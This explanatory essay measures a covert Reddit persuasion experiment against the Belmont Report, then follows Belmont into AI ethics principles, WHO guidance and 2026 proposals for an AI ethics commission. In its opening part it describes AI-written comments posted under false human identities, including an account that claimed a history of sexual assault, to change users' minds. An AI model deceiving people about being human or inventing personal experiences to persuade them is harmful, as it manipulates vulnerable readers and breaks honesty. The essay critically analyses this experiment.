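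Belmont has no legal force in Switzerland, but its three conditions for incomplete disclosure are a useful test of the experiment. The first condition is that the concealment must be truly necessary. The researchers could argue that people respond differently when they know they are debating a machine. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on people who had not consented. That method is an imperfect substitute, because researchers cannot learn from an archive whether a user would have changed their mind. But they could have recruited volunteers and warned them that some of their opponents might be AI. The false identities are harder to defend, because the researchers could have hidden the use of AI without having an account claim a history of sexual assault.

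Belmont also requires it to be clear that any undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and in this case it was not clear. Users of this forum ask strangers to challenge them, so one more argument probably did most of them little harm, and the researchers said that a team member had checked every comment. But the researchers could not know who was reading, and someone who had survived an assault might have confided in an account that claimed the same experience.

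The researchers planned to debrief the community after the experiment, and they sent a first draft of the results to the moderators, who were not the subjects. In an interim summary, the researchers reported commenting on 1,061 posts, of which 478 remained for analysis after they excluded posts that no longer existed. A user who had deleted a post and left the forum might never hear about the experiment.

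*The Menlo Report*, unlike Belmont, tells researchers to treat a platform's owners as stakeholders and to consider what its users have agreed to. The ban on AI comments gave users a reason to believe that they were arguing with people.

The researchers apologized for breaking the rules but maintained that the topic's importance made the study crucial. This defence does not meet the Belmont standard, under which benefits to society can justify risks only if researchers protect the subjects' rights. The bioethicist Samia Hurst similarly argued in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that research participants provide a service, so researchers must tell them about even low risks. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university opened an inquiry and said that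 the results would not be published.

### From biomedical ethics to AI principles

Beauchamp and Childress published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* in 1979, the same year as the Belmont Report. Their four principles are respect for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Belmont puts "do not harm" under beneficence, while they made it a principle of its own. Respect for autonomy is narrower than Belmont's respect for persons, which also includes protecting people who are less able to choose. Beauchamp had wanted the Commission to make the same separation.

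*Introducing ELLIPS* (Rocca, Pistilli and colleagues, 2024) set the two lists side by side and kept them distinct. *Exploring the Ethical Concerns in User Reviews of Mental Health Apps* (Rahman and Chaudhry, 2026) credited the Belmont Report with all four biomedical principles. The mistake is common and often harmless, but it matters in a paper about apps for people with mental health problems. The paper's summary of "respect for autonomy" covers only people's right to decide for themselves and omits the other half of Belmont's principle, which protects people with diminished autonomy.

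Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls applied the four principles to AI in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (2019). They added a fifth, explicability, which means people should be able to understand how a system works and find out who is responsible for it. That year the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, with four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The group did not make beneficence a separate principle.

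| List | Keeps from Belmont | Drops | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauchamp and Childress, 1979 | Autonomy, beneficence, justice | Protection of less autonomous people as part of the first principle | Non-maleficence as a separate principle |
| *The Menlo Report*, 2012 | All three | Nothing | Respect for law and public interest |
| Floridi and Cowls, 2019 | Autonomy, beneficence, justice | The focus on research subjects | Non-maleficence, explicability |
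| EU expert group, 2019 | Autonomy, avoiding harm, fairness | The focus on research subjects; beneficence as a separate principle | Explicability |
| McKee, 2023 | Autonomy, beneficence, justice | The name "respect for persons" | Accountability |
| Greene and colleagues, 2024 | All three | Nothing | Wrongful exclusion as a form of injustice |

The words in the table changed meaning when AI ethics borrowed them. In Belmont, justice governs the choice of subjects for a study, but in the AI lists it usually concerns how an algorithm's decisions affect different groups. Autonomy once meant that a subject could refuse to take part, but in AI ethics it more often means that people keep control over automated systems. McKee observed that AI ethics frameworks promote autonomy but rarely discuss the people who take part in AI research.

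Most lists of AI principles also lack procedures as definite as those the Commission attached to its own. The EU group went further than most by giving developers seven requirements and a checklist, but both were voluntary.

### Medicine's advantages

By 2019 governments, companies and other bodies had issued at least 84 statements of AI ethics principles. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argued that these statements seemed more credible than they should because they resembled medical ethics. He thought principles had worked in medicine, to the extent they had, because of four conditions that AI development lacked.

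Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health and have a fiduciary duty to act in the patient's interest. AI developers work for companies whose main duty is to shareholders, and the people affected by their systems are often not their customers. Over medicine's long history as a profession, doctors have also developed detailed accounts of good conduct. AI developers come from many disciplines and may never see the effects of their decisions.

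His third point was that hospitals, ethics committees and professional boards have learned over decades to turn general principles into rules for particular cases, while AI developers had no tested way to do so. Reasonable people interpret a word like "fairness" in incompatible ways, so developers could agree on the word and still disagree about what it required of a given system.

Finally, a negligent doctor can lose a licence or face a malpractice suit, but a software engineer usually needs no licence, and a professional society can do little more than expel a member. Mittelstadt cited a study in which the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis he cited found that codes reduce unethical behaviour only if an organization builds them into its culture and enforces them. His remedies included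 licences for developers of high-risk systems, independent audits, and case studies of AI products in use.

Mittelstadt's comparison fits the treatment of patients better than it fits research, the topic of the Belmont Report. Researchers do not aim solely at their subjects' well-being, and the doctors who ran the Tuskegee study belonged to an old profession with well-known codes. Shared aims and norms therefore protected research subjects less than his argument implies. This strengthens his point about accountability, since subjects needed rules that someone outside the research team could enforce.

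Elizabeth Seger, a researcher in AI governance, defended AI principles in 2022. She accepted that they give little direct guidance and that companies can use them for show, but argued that critics had overlooked their influence on professional culture. Under the same consent rule, a doctor who believes in patient autonomy will make sure that a patient understands the treatment, while one who believes that "doctor knows best" will get the form signed and move on. Seger therefore wanted both binding rules and principles that lead developers to take the rules seriously. The meta-analysis that Mittelstadt cited fits her position as well as his, because it found that codes need both a supportive culture and enforcement. But Seger did not show that AI principles had yet changed how developers work.

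*From Principles to Process* (Yilma, 2025) moved the argument from the content of AI principles to the institutions behind them. It compared the principles with "Internet bills of rights", declarations of digital rights that multiplied after Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about surveillance and then lost momentum. Yilma expects AI principles to fade in the same way unless a lasting institution clarifies and maintains them. An inventory listed 173 sets of AI guidelines in January 2024, and their authors rarely engaged with one another.

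Yilma also described a case in which law followed principles. The EU guidelines appeared in 2019, and the AI Act came into force in August 2024. He called such principles a "temporary way station" to regulation. Mittelstadt had written that no unified regulatory framework for AI existed, which is no longer true in Europe. The order of events does not prove that the guidelines caused the Act, and Yilma found few other places where legislation had followed principles.

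### Current practice in health research

The World Health Organization (WHO) found a growing gap in the oversight of health research involving AI. One would expect the Belmont tradition to cope best with AI in this field, which already has committees, codes and trained reviewers. WHO's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026), announced in September, covers research that uses AI to analyse health data, research that uses AI as a tool, and research on AI products for health.

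Part of the gap comes from the definition of a research subject. International guidelines let committees exempt studies of public data if no one can identify the individuals in the data. An AI study can qualify for this exemption and still produce a biased or unreliable tool, and WHO notes that such a tool can reach the market in as little as 12 months. Developers may also not realize they are doing research on people, for example when they pay crowdworkers to improve an algorithm.

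Other studies escape review even though they use identifiable data. WHO's main example is a collaboration between DeepMind and Britain's National Health Service, which gave the company identifiable patient records without the patients' explicit consent. Both sides said patients had implicitly consented, and no research ethics committee (the usual name for an IRB outside the United States) approved the project. Some countries still don't require private companies to submit their health research to independent review.

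Few governments have revised their national guidelines for AI. India is an exception. Its medical research council issued guidelines in 2023 that include a review procedure and a checklist for committees. Elsewhere, some committees have added AI principles to their reviews piecemeal, so researchers who work at several sites may face different standards at each.

AI lets researchers produce studies so quickly that a wider mandate for ethics committees could overwhelm the reviewers, many of whom lack the expertise to judge the studies. WHO therefore did not simply recommend that committees review everything. One option is to sort projects by risk, as the EU does in the AI Act, and give the riskiest ones full review. WHO also wants funders, journals, regulators and the bodies that control access to health data to share the work. Committees often approve projects before anyone understands the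 risks, and some of these other bodies could act after approval. WHO's suggestions are not binding.

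## Calls for a Belmont Report for AI, 2019 to 2026

Since 2019, several writers have called for more than the Belmont principles for personal data and AI. They want to repeat the process that produced the principles or pass a law like the National Research Act. They disagree about why the original system worked. Some emphasize the review boards, others the outsiders who sat on them or the system's legal force.

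### Health data

*A Belmont Report for Health Data* (Parasidis, Pike and McGraw, 2019) begins with a gap in American privacy law. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects identifiable records that hospitals, health plans and their contractors hold. It does not cover fitness apps, search engines, retailers or life insurers, and it does not restrict records without identifying details. HIPAA did not forbid Facebook's attempt in 2018 to buy such records and match them with its users' accounts to build health profiles. Ethics review is compulsory only for research under the Common Rule and for research meant to support an application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which leaves out much commercial analysis of health data.

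The three lawyers doubted that more consent forms would solve the problem, because people click "agree" to get the product, even under Europe's stricter privacy law. They wanted to add two tests of fairness. Companies should use data only in ways that people could reasonably expect when they handed it over, and should not use it to make inequality worse. An employer might fairly use data from a wellness programme to improve the programme, but not to decide who gets promoted. These tests give justice a much larger role than it has had in ordinary IRB practice, where consent comes first.

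They also suggested data ethics review boards, made up of developers, analysts, ethicists and representatives of the people the data describes. The boards would review projects that collect, analyse, share or sell health data. A board could come to serve the company that set it up, and Parasidis and colleagues noted that some people already see IRBs as protecting institutions more than participants. As one remedy, they proposed letting courts examine a board's findings and whether the organization had followed its reasonable recommendations.

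They were less definite about who should write the principles, leaving this to "stakeholders". Parasidis told Alabama Medicine that a process like the Belmont Report would be a good blueprint, and that new principles should help frame amendments to the law. The article treats legislation as the ideal, official guidance as a quicker option, and voluntary review as something organizations can do in the meantime. Voluntary review is least likely to restrain a company that expects to profit from the data, as Facebook presumably did.

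### Oversight by non-scientists

In *We've Been Here Before*, the historians Aidinoff and Kaiser focused on who does the overseeing. They compared nuclear secrecy, the biomedical rules of the 1970s and forensic technologies such as the lie detector, and concluded that scientists' voluntary restraint has rarely, if ever, been enough once a powerful technology leaves the laboratory. They valued the IRB because it made federally funded researchers negotiate with people outside their field, including at least one member who represented non-scientific concerns. They conceded that the system could be frustratingly bureaucratic, but said it did not stop research.

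Their fullest example comes from Cambridge, Massachusetts. In February 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California and recommended safety rules for recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different sources. NIH drew on their advice for its June 1976 guidelines. On the evening that officials announced the guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge held a public hearing on the research. A local review board then met twice a week through the autumn, and scientists from Harvard and MIT explained their experiments to residents. In February 1977 the city council adopted an ordinance that went further than the NIH guidelines, adding a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

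The Cambridge board had leverage that the outsider on an IRB lacks, because the city was threatening to ban the research if the board could not agree on acceptable rules. That gave the universities a strong reason to bargain. On an IRB, the other members can outvote the outsider, and the institution appoints every member, including the outsider. Cambridge is therefore better evidence for public oversight than the 1974 Act, but it is hard to copy for AI. A city can inspect laboratories within its limits, but a company can train a model in one place and offer it everywhere.

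Aidinoff and Kaiser also want regular reviews of the technology and the ways people use it. The human-subjects rules show the risk of leaving revision to chance. The last major revision of the Common Rule was the first substantial update in about 40 years. Officials began it in 2011 and finished it in 2017, a longer period than the time since OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The historians found the rules especially weak on data. Few people have agreed to let developers train AI on their medical records or photographs, and researchers who buy data from another company may never deal with the people it describes. The Common Rule works best when the harm happens during data collection, but in AI the harm often comes later, when someone combines the data with other sources or uses the finished system.

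### Patton's proposal and the force of law

*We need a Belmont report for AI* (Patton, 2025) makes the most direct case for copying the precedent. Kevin Patton, a philosopher at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, argues that the United States needs a similar report together with "the legal infrastructure that birthed it". He thinks that limiting the harms of AI before they happen will take a legal framework with "tremendous buy-in" from public and private bodies, and that the Belmont model is well suited to generate that support. He answers the objection that Americans are too polarized for this by arguing that the original report also came out of a fractious period.

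He stresses the report's legal effect, claiming that it changed "with the force of law" how medical professionals ought to treat patients and experimental subjects. This is wrong about the report itself, because researchers' legal duties came from separate regulations, which did not cover ordinary treatment.

Patton could fairly answer that he wants the Act, the report and the regulations together, and that the Act and the regulations had legal force. The Act required IRBs, and according to *Certificates of confidentiality*, a legal study of privacy in research, the department and the FDA incorporated the Belmont principles into their 1981 regulations. The distinction between the report and the legal rules still matters to anyone who wants to copy the model, because a commission could produce an excellent report on AI without creating any new duties for developers.

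A further difficulty is that the department issued its regulations nearly five years before it published the Belmont Report, whereas a reader of Patton's argument might expect a commission to agree on principles before officials turned them into rules. The Commission was therefore improving a system that already existed, and officials with experience of the subject could put its recommendations into regulations they were already writing.

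The principles arguably did influence what came next. The 1981 regulations followed the Commission's work, and IRB members gained a common vocabulary for explaining their decisions. But *The creation of the Belmont Report and its effect on ethical principles* describes scholars as still divided over how much the report affected policy. The order of events suggests that Congress need not wait for agreement on principles before it regulates AI, and that a commission will achieve less if no agency is ready to use its advice.

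The 1974 act doesn't give much support to Patton's hope of preventing harm either, since Congress passed it after newspapers had exposed a study that had been running for 40 years. The Cambridge ordinance is a better precedent for his purpose, because residents acted out of fear of a leak and had rules in place while the field was still young.

### Buy-in

Both chambers passed the Act by large majorities, even though the early 1970s were, as Patton says, a fractious time. The serious opposition came from the medical profession, and Congress overcame it partly by choosing Kennedy's advisory commission over Humphrey's regulatory board. The model did win support, but in exchange Congress gave up the strong regulator that the Tuskegee panel had wanted.

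The politics of AI differ in one respect that helps Patton's case. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026), the lawyer Zoë Baird observes that leaders of the major AI developers are themselves warning of catastrophe and calling for regulation and a slowdown. She concludes that the debate over whether the government must act should be over. That conclusion is a little hasty. Beecher also exposed dangers in his own profession, yet he still preferred the investigator's conscience to outside rules. An executive can sincerely ask for regulation and then oppose any particular regulator. Baird herself describes Congress and the president as far from consensus on what the government should do.

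### Who pays for the research

The 1974 Act made IRBs a condition of Public Health Service research money, which universities badly wanted. The companies that build the largest AI models get most of their money from investors and customers. If Congress made ethics review a condition of federal grants for AI research, the requirement would reach university laboratories but miss most of the work that worries Patton.

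But grants were never the government's only means of control. *Certificates of confidentiality* explains that Congress also extended federal oversight of human subjects through the statutes that created and strengthened the FDA. A drug company that pays for its own trial must still follow the FDA's rules if it wants to use the results to get approval to sell a product.

Some medical AI already needs FDA clearance, while a general chatbot usually needs no federal approval before it goes on sale. To regulate chatbots the same way, Congress would have to require approval and give an agency the power to refuse it. Congress could also attach conditions to federal contracts, but these would bind only companies that want the government's business. The funding objection therefore rules out a literal copy of the 1974 Act, but not a law that uses other means. Such a law would look more like the FDA's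 than like the 1974 Act.

### People outside the study

The Belmont system protects people whom researchers can identify as subjects. *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, discusses the many people who are experimented on without being treated as subjects. It argues that social media and generative AI constantly expose people to experiments without the institutional checks that medicine has, and one of its examples is the testing of biometric and payment systems in refugee camps. A refugee who depends on the camp for food is in much the same position as the prisoner in the Belmont Report, so a commission could apply the report's reasoning about voluntariness almost unchanged.

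Consent to research does not protect people harmed by a finished system. Aidinoff and Kaiser cite a government evaluation of nearly 200 face recognition algorithms, most of which wrongly matched images of West African men more than 100 times as often as images of Eastern European men. Police in the United States have wrongfully arrested several Black men after bad matches. None of these men had enrolled in a study, so no consent form could have protected them. Under current federal rules, IRBs also should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among the risks of the research, so a board could follow the rules perfectly and still approve the work behind a dangerous product.

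Research can harm a group even when its members agreed to take part. Members of the Havasupai tribe gave genetic samples to researchers at Arizona State University, and the tribe sued when scientists used the samples for purposes the donors had not agreed to. The findings concerned the whole tribe, including people who had given no samples.

Defenders of the precedent can point to earlier extensions of the Belmont principles. *The Menlo Report* asks computer scientists to consider everyone a study might harm. *A Human Rights Framework for AI Research Worthy of Public Trust*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, similarly argues that the principles are "not sufficient unto themselves" but that researchers can update and expand them. In footnote 3 of the Belmont Report, the National Commission left the problem of social experimentation to a later body, and a commission on AI could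 take it up.

But it would need a substitute for individual consent, and the Belmont Report does not supply one. The Cambridge hearings are a possible model. When a risk falls on a whole community, no one can ask each resident to sign a form, but residents can question the scientists in public and their elected council can refuse permission. Individuals then lose their veto, and a majority may accept a risk that falls mainly on a minority, so the Commission's concern with the fair distribution of burdens would still be needed.

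### Principles or institutions

People who accept the Belmont principles may see no reason for a new commission to write more. Greene, whose team applied them to training data, told NIST, "There's no need to reinvent the wheel." Mittelstadt's criticism of AI ethics supports this view, because he found that the field lacked professional accountability and tested ways of putting principles into practice. Governments, companies and expert groups have already published well over a hundred sets of guidelines. On this view, a commission that spent two years drafting another set would be working on the part of the problem closest to being solved.

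Vardit Ravitsky, who heads the Hastings Center for Bioethics, disagrees. She told States Newsroom for *Bipartisan US Senate proposal on AI ethics panel good step but incomplete* (2026) that a technology's rollout goes better when people have thought about principles beforehand, because regulators and courts then have guidance. The National Commission's history partly supports her, because its work on particular subjects, such as children and prisoners, gave the general principles much of their content. If Congress asked a new commission for general values, it would probably produce another list, but it might produce something the existing lists lack if asked to settle specific questions about AI, such as when a company may test a system on its users without telling them.

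### Commissions before Congress

On 23 July 2026, Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Raphael Warnock, a Democrat, introduced a bill to create the nearest current equivalent to the National Commission. Their *Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act* (2026) would establish a United States Commission on Human Dignity to advise on AI, robotics, biotechnology, neurotechnology and new clinical technologies. In their summary, from the Senate Commerce Committee, the sponsors compare the commission to "previous bioethics commissions" and call it "non-regulatory".

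| | National Commission, 1974 | Commission on Human Dignity, proposed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 11, exactly five of them researchers | 17 experts, with no quota for researchers |
| Appointed by | Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare | President (5), congressional leaders (8), senior members of two committees (4) |
| Main task | To identify principles for research on human subjects | To defend human dignity in federal science and technology policy |
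| Power to regulate | None | None |
| Duty to answer its advice | Secretary had to act or publish reasons for refusing | None |
| Duration | 24 months | Until 1 October 2032 |

The most important difference is that the new commission would report each year to the president and two congressional committees, none of whom would have to respond. A deadline for responding, like the one in the 1974 Act, would help only if the person who had to respond had power over the subject. In 1974 the Secretary ran the department that funded much of the research. No single official has comparable authority over AI developers.

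Congress also gave the National Commission a more open question than Cruz and Warnock would give theirs. The National Commission had to identify the principles that should govern research. Cruz and Warnock would instruct their commission in advance to defend human dignity, and their bill describes human beings as unique, embodied and "endowed with a rational and moral nature". Commissioners could write dissents, but those who reject that description would be at odds with their instructions. The proposed commission would study federal policy, so it would address the conduct of private companies only indirectly. Federal agencies would have to provide information on request, but companies would not.

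Julian Jonker, who teaches business ethics at the University of Pennsylvania, told States Newsroom that the commission might turn out "fairly partisan". His concern is reasonable, because if one party held the White House and both chambers, its leaders could choose 11 of the 17 members, more than the nine needed for a quorum, and the other party would choose only six. Jonker also thought the focus on bioethics left out matters that most people associate with AI, including lost jobs and deepfakes. Ravitsky supports the bill but wants AI developers involved, since the other members will need to understand the technology. The 1974 Act offers a way to include them, as it guaranteed researchers a place but kept them in the minority.

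Senators Mark Warner and Mike Rounds introduced a separate bill on employment, *To establish the Economy of the Future Commission* (2026), in March, and two House members introduced a companion bill in April. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the commission would include lawmakers and industry leaders and deliver two reports within 13 months, on subjects such as retraining, unemployment insurance and tax. It would work faster and have a narrower focus than the Cruz-Warnock commission, but it would give economic advice and has little to do with research ethics.

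An advisory commission may let Congress appear to have dealt with AI while putting off regulation. Congress did something similar in 1974. The Cruz-Warnock commission would be a cheap way to put off regulation, at $2 million a year. But a commission can also prepare the way for a regulator. An earlier bill, the *National AI Commission Act* of 2023, would have had a commission study whether a new oversight structure for powerful general-purpose AI was feasible and send Congress its first proposals, including any urgent ones, within six months.

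Other lawmakers want to create an agency without first convening a commission. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed one in September 2026, in a bill that would also ban artificial superintelligence, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Baird wants a bipartisan commission, modelled on those that followed the Cold War and the attacks of 11 September 2001, but she also wants the government to take some steps immediately, such as requiring independent reviewers inside AI companies. That meets much of the objection to commissions, because companies would face new duties while the commission deliberated.

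In November, Senate Democrats were debating how to put guardrails around AI quickly in the next Congress, and one senator had proposed a select committee, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). The present Congress ends in early January 2027. Any 2026 bills it has not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.
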